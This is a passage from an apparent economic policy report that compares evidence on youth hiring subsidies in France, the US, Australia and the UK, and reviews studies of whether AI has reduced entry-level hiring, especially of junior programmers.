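Before that, the employer has to register and submit each vacancy for approval. According to the guidance, *Youth Jobs Grant*, checking the employer should take up to ten working days and checking a vacancy up to five, and the vacancy can take another two to go live. Employers who need someone quickly may not wait. Those who use the grant must also keep records for seven years. When an MP asked in November, the government could not yet say how many grants it had awarded (UK Parliament's *Youth Guarantee* (2026)), so it is too early to know how much the process puts employers off.

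Some of this paperwork has a purpose. An employer can't claim for a person it recruited before the government accepted the vacancy. This rule prevents the late claims that early versions of the American credit allowed, and it means employers know about the subsidy before they choose whom to hire. But the government still can't tell whether they would have filled the vacancy anyway.

Making subsidies easier to claim doesn't necessarily lower the cost of an additional job. When Wisconsin let employers file claims electronically, approved claims rose by half, but hiring didn't clearly rise. Automatic payment lowers administrative costs and helps small firms that can't afford a contractor to handle the forms. But if employers would have made most of the hires anyway, the government also pays for more of those hires.

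## Do hiring subsidies work better in a recession than in a lasting shift?

A French hiring credit created jobs quickly and cheaply in the recession of 2009, but the economists who evaluated it estimate that a permanent version would have cost about four times as much per job. Hiring subsidies can also fail in a recession. Australia's pandemic credit attracted about 1% of the hires that the government had planned. The nearest evidence on lasting shifts comes from older Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition. They benefited from a subsidy paid to them instead of their employers.

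### Why the length of the gap matters

A recession is a cyclical, or temporary, fall in demand for labour. Suppose a shop assistant costs £13 an hour to employ. In a recession the shop has fewer customers, and an extra assistant brings in only £11 an hour. A year later the customers are back, and the same assistant brings in £14. A subsidy of £2 an hour for that year keeps the job going until the shop no longer needs the money.

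A structural shift is a lasting change in the work employers want people to do. If customers have moved online for good, the assistant still brings in £11 an hour after a year, so the shop loses £2 an hour by keeping them once the subsidy ends. The assistant will stay in work only if they have learned enough in that year to bring in £13, or can use what they learned at another employer. A temporary subsidy in a structural shift therefore has a lasting effect only if workers learn enough while it runs. This seems to have happened in Sweden, where the gains in youth employment outlasted the tax cut, but not in Jordan, where most of the gains from wage vouchers disappeared when the vouchers expired.

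Some economists have argued that subsidies are weakest in recessions, because cheaper staff won't help firms sell more if they have too few customers. When the US Congress passed a hiring credit in 2010, Gary Becker and Richard Posner predicted that it would raise wages and churning (replacing workers to claim the credit again) but do very little for employment. The near-zero response to Sweden's payroll tax cut in the deep recession of 2009 supports this view, but French employers responded to a different kind of subsidy in the same year.

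### France's credit for small firms

On 4 December 2008, French President Nicolas Sarkozy announced *zéro charges* ("zero contributions"), which refunded employers' social security contributions for new low-paid workers until the end of 2009. Firms could claim it if they had averaged fewer than ten full-time-equivalent employees earlier in 2008 and hired someone for at least a month. At the minimum wage, the credit cut the cost of employing the worker by 12%, up to €2,400 over a year. The relief shrank as pay rose, reaching zero at 1.6 times the minimum wage. Firms could claim for workers of any age, including replacements for workers who had left. They had to send in a one-page form and the employment contract.

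The government had kept the plan secret, so firms could not delay hiring in order to claim. They also could not shrink to qualify, because the size rule used staff numbers from before the announcement. *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) could therefore compare firms with six to ten employees to firms with ten to 14. The smaller firms had grown more slowly every year from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 growth fell by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller firms and 1.6 points in the larger ones.

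After adjusting for other differences between the firms, the researchers estimate that the credit raised employment growth by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. The effect was statistically clear by the end of February 2009, three months after the announcement. Almost all of the increase was in low-paid jobs that qualified for the credit. Wages did not rise, and firms did not dismiss more workers to make room for subsidised ones. The researchers also did not find that firms with 10 to 20 employees did worse in places where small firms used the credit more, but the credit covered only about 1% of French jobs, too few to do competitors much harm.

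In November 2009 the firms in the study received €3.6 million from the credit, which had created about 5,200 jobs at those firms. That is roughly €700 a month for each additional job, a quarter of what the job cost the employer. Cahuc and colleagues estimate that the government saved about the same amount on benefits, which would make the net cost zero. This assumes that the extra workers would otherwise have been unemployed and claiming benefits similar to those of other people hired with the credit.

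Although the cost was low, most of the subsidised hires were probably not additional. About a quarter of small firms claimed the credit, and about a quarter of the staff at those firms had been hired with it, so it covered roughly 6% of small firms' jobs. Employment rose by only 0.8%. These figures imply that almost 90% of the subsidised jobs would have existed without the credit, similar to the 86% deadweight that Cominetti and colleagues assume for Britain's Youth Jobs Grant. But the French government paid only about €90 a month for each subsidised worker, while the British government pays £3,000 for each hire.

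What happened to the jobs afterwards is less clear. The government extended the credit to hires made up to June 2010 but began basing eligibility on firms' staff numbers in 2009, which spoiled the comparison. The estimates for late 2010 show no sharp fall in employment at small firms after the credit ended, but Cahuc and colleagues warn that these estimates are probably biased.

### What a permanent credit would have cost

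Cahuc and colleagues then used the French results to build a model of the labour market and estimate what other versions of the credit would have cost. The table shows the government's monthly cost for each additional job, as a percentage of the average wage and before subtracting savings on benefits.

| Who can claim, and what happens to wages | Unexpected, for one year | In every recession | All the time |
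|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of firms | 25% | 50% | 97% |
| All firms, wages fixed | 26% | 53% | 106% |
| All firms, wages free to rise | 27% | 101% | 256% |

A one-year credit is cheap because it covers only workers hired that year. Under a permanent credit, a firm gets the money each time it replaces someone who leaves, so it eventually claims for its whole staff. The government is then in effect subsidising every job, including the great majority that would have existed anyway. Each additional job costs the government 97% to 106% of the wage, about as much as paying the worker's whole wage directly.

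If wages can rise, they add to the cost. When every firm is trying to hire more people, workers can find another job more easily and hold out for better pay, so firms hire fewer people than they would if wages stayed fixed. A one-year credit ends before this matters much. A permanent credit changes workers' prospects for good, so it raises pay much more. For young people on the minimum wage, the rows with fixed wages are probably the better guide, at least while many of them are out of work.

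A credit that the government promises to bring back in every recession costs two to four times as much as an unexpected one. This is partly because French recessions last 25 months on average, so the credit covers more hires. But the promise itself also raises the cost. When the researchers assumed that recessions lasted only a year and wages could rise, a promised credit open to all firms still cost about half the wage for each additional job, twice as much as an unexpected one. Firms that expect a credit can also put off hiring until it begins, although this made little difference in the model.

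These simulations depend on how small firms hiring low-paid workers behaved in one year. The model also assumes that subsidies don't affect how many people lose their jobs. In Sweden, most of the gain came from young people staying in work longer, so the model may overstate the cost of permanent subsidies. In the journal version, Cahuc and colleagues (2019) attribute the credit's success largely to the fact that it was unanticipated, temporary, and covered jobs with rigid wages. A subsidy meant to offset a lasting fall in demand for junior workers could not remain unanticipated or temporary for long.

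### American credits for creating jobs

Before the 2008 financial crisis, most of the evidence on whether hiring credits help in recessions came from the US New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978. Unlike the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, it covered all kinds of workers and rewarded firms for adding jobs. Two early studies, one by Jeffrey Perloff and Michael Wachter and the other by John Bishop, found that it raised employment. But the credit applied to the whole country at once, while the economy was recovering from a severe recession, so there was no good way to tell what employment would have been without it.

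States offer a better test because they introduced their own credits at different times. In *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, Neumark and Grijalva listed 147 state credits from 1969 to 2012 and compared monthly employment in states with and without them. To account for the business cycle, they predicted each state's employment from its mix of industries and national trends in those industries.

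Between 1995 and 2011, introducing a credit of any kind changed employment by just 0.01% after a year, but the effect depended on the credit's rules. Refundable credits, which pay out even if the firm owes no tax, raised employment by 0.44%. Refundability should matter most in a recession, because a firm that is making losses gets nothing straight away from an ordinary tax credit. Credits that the state could take back from firms that missed their job targets raised employment by 0.42%, though this estimate was not statistically significant. Arkansas, for example, could demand all of its money back, with interest and a penalty, if a firm did not create 100 jobs within two years.

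A credit's rules seemed to matter more between 2007 and 2011, during and after the Great Recession. Credits with repayment rules then raised employment by 0.82% after a year, and credits for hiring unemployed people raised it by 1.16%. Neumark and Grijalva suggest that being unemployed carries less stigma when many good workers have lost their jobs. But the estimate for refundable credits was no longer statistically significant, and credits in general were associated with lower employment.

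These results are weaker evidence than the French ones. The estimate for credits aimed at unemployed people depends on four changes in state policy. Neumark and Grijalva tested many kinds of credit, and some of the apparent effects, including the one for refundable credits, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. States may also have introduced credits when they expected a recovery. The researchers found no sign that past job growth predicted when states introduced credits, but could not rule out that forecasts did.

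They also found some evidence that credits raised hiring by much more than employment, which suggests churning. Researchers found no sign of churning in Wisconsin or France. The study did not estimate deadweight or what the states spent, so we cannot calculate a cost per additional job from it.

### Why Australia's JobMaker failed

Australia's JobMaker Hiring Credit was meant to help young people through the pandemic recession. It paid employers A$200 a week for up to a year for each new worker aged 16 to 29, and A$100 a week for those aged 30 to 35. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *JobMaker Hiring Credit scheme*, the workers had to be additional employees hired between 7 October 2020 and 6 October 2021.

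The government budgeted A$4 billion to support 450,000 jobs. SmartCompany, a business news site, reported that employers had hired 5,278 people under the scheme by 6 September 2021.

Even under the original plan, Treasury officials expected only 45,000 of JobMaker's 450,000 jobs to be additional, according to the opposition politicians Chalmers and O'Connor (2020) in *Hiring Credit Will Only Create 10 Per Cent of Promised Jobs*. On those figures, each additional job would have cost the government almost A$90,000. If the same 10% applied to the hires employers actually made, JobMaker created about 530 jobs.

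One reason for the low take-up was timing. *JobMaker is creating just 10 jobs a week* (The New Daily, March 2021) noted that unemployment had fallen faster than expected. JobMaker and Britain's Kickstart scheme both came too late to do much in the worst of the downturn, whereas the French credit applied from the day it was announced and worked within months.

Firms may also have found JobMaker too much trouble. In *JobMaker fails to boost employment*, the business adviser JPR Business Group blamed a lack of awareness and the number of tests that employers and workers had to pass for a fairly small reward. This is one adviser's opinion, but the response to Australia's apprentice wage subsidy gives it some support. Employers rushed to claim that subsidy, which began in the same month and paid far more than JobMaker's maximum of A$10,400. Rules that make sure a job is additional may lower deadweight,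 but they can also put employers off claiming a small payment.

### Wage insurance for workers displaced by trade

All of these credits were for downturns. Factory closures caused by foreign competition are closer to a lasting shift, since the jobs rarely come back. Until 2022, the US ran Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs this way. It offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits, and people aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead.

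Wage insurance paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. A worker who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job got $5,000 a year. Payments usually stopped at $10,000 in total, and only people earning $50,000 or less in the new job qualified. The money went straight to the worker, and employers didn't know who was eligible.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 people who lost jobs at about 1,000 firms. They compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those just under. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which lowers employment, so they measured the same difference at firms whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected, and subtracted it.

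People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the first two years than workers just under the age limit. The gap had closed after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned about $18,000 (26%) more, excluding the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from being out of work for about three months less.

People with the insurance earned no less in their new jobs than people without it, although the researchers had expected them to accept worse jobs because the insurance made up half the drop in pay. Employers offer people less the longer they are out of work, so finding work sooner seems to have offset the lower pay they were willing to take. The effect was similar in places with high and low unemployment, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the state of the economy.

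Hyman and colleagues estimate that the insurance gained the government about $10,800 per eligible worker through lower unemployment benefits and higher taxes, more than the roughly $3,100 it cost in payments and administration.

Supporters had also hoped that wage insurance would move people out of declining industries, but it had no such effect. About 63% of the workers just under 50 changed industry within three years anyway. Hyman and colleagues point out that younger workers might respond more because they have longer to benefit from new skills.

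Wage insurance has worked less well in Canada and Germany than in the United States. A Canadian trial paid 75% of lost wages but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that, so the same deadline would have excluded many of them. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

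The American scheme was also tiny, covering less than 0.3% of people making new claims for unemployment benefits. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary for the New York Fed, warns that employers might offer lower wages under a larger scheme if they knew the government would make up part of the difference. A larger scheme could also take jobs from people who weren't insured, which a comparison of 49- and 51-year-olds can't measure. In March 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, and LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

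Wage insurance can't help young people who have never had a job, because they have no previous wage to insure. Another Canadian scheme, the Self-Sufficiency Project for people leaving welfare, suggests a way around this. It paid half the gap between a person's earnings and a fixed amount, whatever they had earned before. According to Hyman and colleagues, it raised employment and earnings by about as much as the American wage insurance and also paid for itself. But people had to find full-time work within a year, and such a subsidy can't help if there are no jobs.

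### The case for a permanent wage subsidy

If the gap between what a job pays and what people need to earn is going to last, there is an argument for a subsidy that lasts too. The economist Edmund Phelps proposed one for low-paid Americans in 1994. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, published a new version in 2025, in which the government would add money to each pay packet. Glasner and Ozimek, in *How to end low-wage work forever*, set the subsidy at 80% of the difference between the worker's hourly wage and a target of 80% of the national median:

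subsidy = 0.8 × ($16 − wage)

The target wage is set at $16 an hour, 80% of the 2024 median of $20. The subsidy covers 80% of the gap between a worker's wage and the target, so someone earning $8 an hour would get $6.40 more, and someone earning $12 would get $3.20. If it covered the whole gap, workers below the target would gain nothing from a raise up to $16. Employers would have to pay at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25. At that wage the subsidy is $7, so nobody could profit by inventing a job and sharing the subsidy.

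About 21 million Americans earn less than $16 an hour, and two-thirds of them are women. A wage subsidy would particularly help workers without children, including most young people, because they get very little from the existing US tax credit for low earners. It would have no age limit to make employers prefer a 24-year-old to a 25-year-old. Glasner and Ozimek also hope it would bring some of the nearly 10 million men aged 25 to 54 who are out of work back into jobs. They argue that it would suit a shock from AI because it would grow automatically if people had to move into lower-paid jobs.

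The annual cost would be $12,800 for a full-time worker on $8 an hour and $6,400 for one on $12. Glasner and Ozimek do not give a total cost. If all 21 million worked full time and earned an average of $13 an hour, the government would pay about $100 billion a year, before counting any extra tax revenue or savings on benefits. Many work part time, so the cost would probably be lower.

They compare their $12,800 with the cost of other policies, such as $154,000 per job created by stricter rules on buying American goods. But the $12,800 is the cost per subsidised worker, and most of those workers already have jobs. If one in ten of the subsidised jobs would not exist without the subsidy, each job created would cost $128,000. This distinction matters less if the main aim is to raise low pay, because money for people who already work serves that aim. Cahuc and colleagues judge permanent subsidies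 by the number of jobs created, and on that measure the subsidies look very expensive.

Glasner and Ozimek's further claim that the whole subsidy would go to workers is doubtful. If an employer cut a worker's pay from $12 to $11, the subsidy would make up 80 cents of the lost dollar. Employers could therefore lower pay, or hold back raises, without losing many staff. Competition for workers would limit this, but the federal minimum wage is too low to prevent it.

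A subsidy with a $16 target would also miss many junior jobs because they pay more than that. A trainee analyst on $25 an hour would get nothing, and the firm would have no new reason to hire one. The subsidy would help the trainee only if they lost that job, or never got it, and took work that paid less than $16.

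## Is AI reducing entry-level hiring?

According to the best-designed study so far, from November 2026, AI has cut the hiring of junior programmers at large firms. The evidence for other occupations is weaker. Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse than young people in other jobs. But hiring in the exposed jobs began to slow before ChatGPT came out, and economists disagree about how much of the later fall AI caused.

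### The American payroll records

Much of the debate started with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The main US household survey covers about 50,000 workers of all ages, too few to follow young people in particular occupations.

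The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or help with. Programmers and customer service agents rank high, and nursing aides rank low. The researchers then compared employment growth across the groups since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In the November 2025 version, which uses data through September, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. This estimate compares workers within the same firm, so firms that cut hiring equally in every job don't affect it. Older workers showed no comparable fall.

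Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the paper in August with data to June 2026, and now put the shortfall at 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Both figures use a simpler measure that doesn't adjust for what happened at each firm. The researchers still report within-firm estimates, which point the same way, but these were sensitive to changes in how they processed the data.

The 19% is a relative fall, not a count of lost jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Of every 100 workers of this age in November 2022, 57 were in the exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. If the exposed occupations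 had matched the others' growth, they would have had about 63 young workers, 12 more than they did. About half of that gap is a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that did not occur.

The gap can also grow without any loss of jobs overall. If a young person becomes a nursing aide instead of a programmer, employment falls in one group and rises in the other.

Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

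### Other explanations

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that a general slowdown in hiring could produce the same pattern. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where firms neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them as others age out.

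On its own, this explains why young workers did worse than older ones, but not why young people in exposed occupations did worse than young people elsewhere. That would require hiring to have slowed more in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the larger slowdown to interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, industries the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed.

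The timing supports explanations other than AI, at least for the early part of the fall in hiring. Job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, when few large firms had built AI into their work. Adverts for junior and senior jobs also fell roughly in parallel.

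That last pattern seems to have changed since their data ended in August 2025. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, when American entry-level adverts were 7.5% lower than a year earlier and senior adverts were 14.7% higher. People with more than ten years' experience also sent 30% of the applications for junior jobs.

Another possible cause is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI did boom in 2020 relative to the least exposed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 18 points below it. If firms were only correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

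The third candidate is remote work. New recruits learn more slowly when they rarely see their colleagues, which makes them less attractive to hire, and many of the jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They found that the link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring weakened once they accounted for working from home.

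Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
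|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 (± 7) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (± 8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (± 9) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (± 10) |
| All three | −8.0 (± 11) |

Interest rates do not appear to explain the gap, but the test is weak because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs. Better evidence against this explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

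The Stanford team copied Lambert and Schindler's remote-work analysis as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts instead of payroll records. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other by role.

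Adjusting for education makes the most difference, halving the gap and leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It could also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The payroll data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

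SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by another group of Stanford economists, finds that with the added controls the fall in entry-level employment is not notable until 2024. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the later fall than of the earlier one, because by 2024 the models were much better and more firms used them.

### Do other American data agree?

National surveys show a much smaller gap in young workers' job growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI than payroll records do. Among clients of the payroll processor ADP, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points and not statistically significant. ADP's clients tend to be larger firms, and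 jobs missing from their payrolls may have moved to firms outside the sample.

The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is above 20 points in both. They differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew much faster in the exposed occupations according to the Census Bureau's survey, but slightly more slowly according to ADP. Changes in how the Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. The finding is therefore fairly secure for office industries but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

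*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, also finds a fall, using government employment records. It compares industries within states and finds that early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of fewer hires. But it measures exposure by industry, not occupation, so it treats a programmer and a cashier at the same bank as equally exposed.

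Unemployment figures are less alarming. The economists Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for those in the least exposed. Still, graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

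Some young people may also be working for themselves, which payroll records don't capture. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the number of self-employed people without staff rose by 20% between 2022–23 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. But these figures cover workers of all ages, and a new graduate with no clients or reputation is less likely than an experienced consultant to set up alone.

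### What happens when a firm adopts AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones that use AI. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used American résumés and job adverts to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. Junior employment at the adopters fell by about 9% relative to the other firms because the adopters slowed their hiring, while senior employment did not change.

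Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which weakens this comparison. If adopters had been growing unusually fast, their hiring might have slowed anyway. Studies of South Africa's youth wage subsidy had the same problem.

Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) largely avoids this problem. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, before the company launched GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for businesses, in January 2023. Large firms review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule and can buy new tools more easily during a review. GitHub and its customers set these schedules before Copilot existed, so the timing of a firm's review should be unrelated to its hiring plans.

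A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring fewer technical staff. From these two differences, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring from about 55 people to 39, or 29%, at firms that adopted it because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers did not change, and neither did departures.

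The researchers found that contract reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on later hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants. If the reviews had coincided with general budget cuts, hiring of accountants should have fallen too.

Copilot reduced junior technical hiring mainly in jobs that consist largely of writing code. Before the launch, 72% of junior technical recruits went into such jobs, and the estimates imply that adoption reduces the share to 52%. Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate.

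Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2% of the workforce at these firms, which employ 8,000 people on average. Some of the programmers they didn't hire may have found work at smaller companies, so the study can't show how many jobs the economy lost. But the effect could be larger now, because the study's data end in June 2025 and coding tools have become far more capable since then.

Raymond and Dillon's results also support part of the sceptics' case. They estimate that an economy-wide contraction explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Even firms that never adopted Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

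This narrows the dispute considerably for programming, where AI and the downturn have both reduced junior hiring. No comparable study covers most other office work, so the argument there still relies on comparing occupations that differ in many ways besides AI.

### Evidence from Europe

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find that AI has had almost no effect on jobs in Denmark. Most Danish employers in exposed occupations have introduced AI chatbots, and workers say the tools make them more productive. But earnings and hours at these workplaces had not changed two years after ChatGPT's launch, and they can rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs. Young Danes' employment did fall, but the researchers found that AI wasn't the reason.

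This is strong evidence against a large early effect because it links surveys on who used AI to official employment records. But it covers only the period up to late 2024, and the American gap has widened most clearly since then.

Results from elsewhere in Europe are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites Lodefalk and colleagues, who found weaker employment or hiring among young Swedes in occupations highly exposed to AI. It also cites a German study by Arntz and colleagues, in which the link between AI exposure and employment of people aged 20 to 29 was negative but not statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession. Arntz and colleagues see the recession as the main cause.

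OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible for young people's worsening prospects, because the trend began before ChatGPT. This timing shows that the trend has at least one other cause, but it doesn't rule out that AI has since made it worse.

Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms from June to August 2026. Most thought AI would not change their hiring over the next two years, but 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level workers because of it, and only 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced workers, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. Managers may be wrong about their own future decisions, and large firms are overrepresented in the sample.

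In an experiment within the survey, Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra junior work. They randomly varied whether the work was routine, such as maintaining data, or needed judgement, such as giving customers individual advice. Managers then rated, from one to five, how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring someone. The average was 3.2 for routine work and about half a point lower for work that needed judgement. Junior jobs that consist of routine tasks therefore seem most at risk, which fits the finding that Copilot mainly affected jobs made up of coding.

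### Korea's 98.6%

In August 2026, the South Korean government blamed AI for part of the country's youth employment problem. It cited a finding that 98.6% of the 211,000 youth jobs lost in three years were in industries highly exposed to AI (Kim, 2026, *청년 일자리에 43조 투입*).

*AI Diffusion and Youth Employment* (Oh and Han, 2025), a note by two Bank of Korea economists, uses national pension records to compare the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 in July 2022 and July 2025. The number fell by 211,000, and industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 208,000 (98.6%) of that decline. Over the same period, people in their 50s gained 146,000 jobs in those industries.

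The figure shows where the net loss occurred but not its cause. It counts everyone in an exposed industry, including people whose own work AI can't do. Because the percentage compares two net changes, it is sensitive to small changes outside the exposed industries. If youth jobs in the other industries had risen by 3,000 instead of falling by 3,000, the total loss would have been 205,000 and the exposed industries' share would have been 101%. Korea's young population is also shrinking, so youth jobs would probably have fallen somewhat without AI, though that doesn't explain why the fall was concentrated in exposed industries.

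Asia Business Daily's *190,000 Youth Jobs Lost* reports one month's labour force survey, in which youth employment was down by about 190,000. Two highly exposed sectors (information and communications, and professional, scientific and technical services) accounted for 98,000 of that, or about half, compared with nearly all in the figure above. The survey covers a different period and the article counts fewer industries as exposed, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the share depends on definitions.

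Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) reports updated Bank of Korea figures showing a loss of 285,000 youth jobs in the four years to June 2026, 94% of them in exposed industries. Unlike in the American data, more young people are also leaving or losing jobs in these industries. Samil Oh, who leads the research, said AI was not the only cause. Korean firms had long preferred experienced recruits, and he thinks AI accelerated a change that had already begun.

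### The people a subsidy would need to reach

The strongest evidence of harm from AI is for people who would have become junior programmers, many of whom have degrees. In Korea, the unemployment rate is now 7.0% for young people with four-year degrees and 5.4% for those with less education. The two rates used to be similar. Past hiring subsidies mostly targeted other young people, such as those from families on food stamps or those who had been out of work for months.

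Graduates rarely meet the conditions of these schemes. Someone who can't find work as a junior analyst may take a shop job within a few weeks, before they have been out of work long enough to qualify. Part of the harm then falls on whoever would otherwise have had the shop job. So far, graduates don't seem to be moving into such jobs on a large scale in the US. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years.

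Opening the schemes to all graduates would raise deadweight, because most graduates find work without help. Kickstart also did little for graduates. The payments are small too, since a £3,000 grant covers 10% of a £30,000 graduate salary for one year, not much more than the Italian apprenticeship discount that had no effect on hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment also fell in the most exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Across occupations with so few graduates, the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers aged 30. Existing schemes would reach some of these people, but a scheme with an age limit of 25 would miss many.

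It is also hard to identify who has lost out. When imports closed an American factory, the government knew who had worked there and could offer them wage insurance. American firms have mostly responded to AI by not hiring, so there is no list of the people they would otherwise have hired. A subsidy would have to cover everyone in a broad group, such as all recent graduates or all new hires in certain occupations.

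## Is there an economic case for subsidising junior work that AI can do?

In theory there is a case, because junior work also trains people. A firm that automates it saves money now and leaves the economy with fewer experts later. But the economists who have modelled this problem recommend different remedies, and none considers an ordinary hiring credit the best one. Their models also don't estimate how much the lost training is worth.

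### Why a firm might automate too much

First-year lawyers learn by doing work that clients pay for, such as reviewing contracts. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano notes that a law firm can bill this work at $400 to $600 an hour, which pays for the training before a rival can hire the lawyer away. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm no longer needs a first-year lawyer to earn that income. It will still train one if it expects to profit later, but Becker's work on training and Acemoglu and Pischke's both imply that it counts only the part of the return it can keep. The rest goes to the lawyer and to later employers.

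In an invented example, a junior analyst costs a firm $60,000 a year, does work worth $45,000 and learns things that will be worth $10,000 to the firm later. That leaves the firm $5,000 short, which a subsidy could cover. If AI then takes over many of the analyst's tasks and the remaining work is worth only $25,000, the gap grows to $25,000, or 42% of pay. The gap recurs every year, because AI won't get worse at the job.

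Whether the government should fill that gap depends on what the training is worth to everyone else. In the table, each year of training is assumed to be worth another $20,000 to the analyst and later employers. In the last column, the value of training doubles because AI also makes trained analysts more productive.

| Dollars per junior per year | Before AI | AI does much of the work | AI also doubles the value of training |
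|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of employing the junior | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Value of the junior's work | 45,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Future value to the firm | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Subsidy needed to close the gap | 5,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Future value to the worker and later employers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Net gain, counting everyone | 15,000 | −5,000 | 25,000 |

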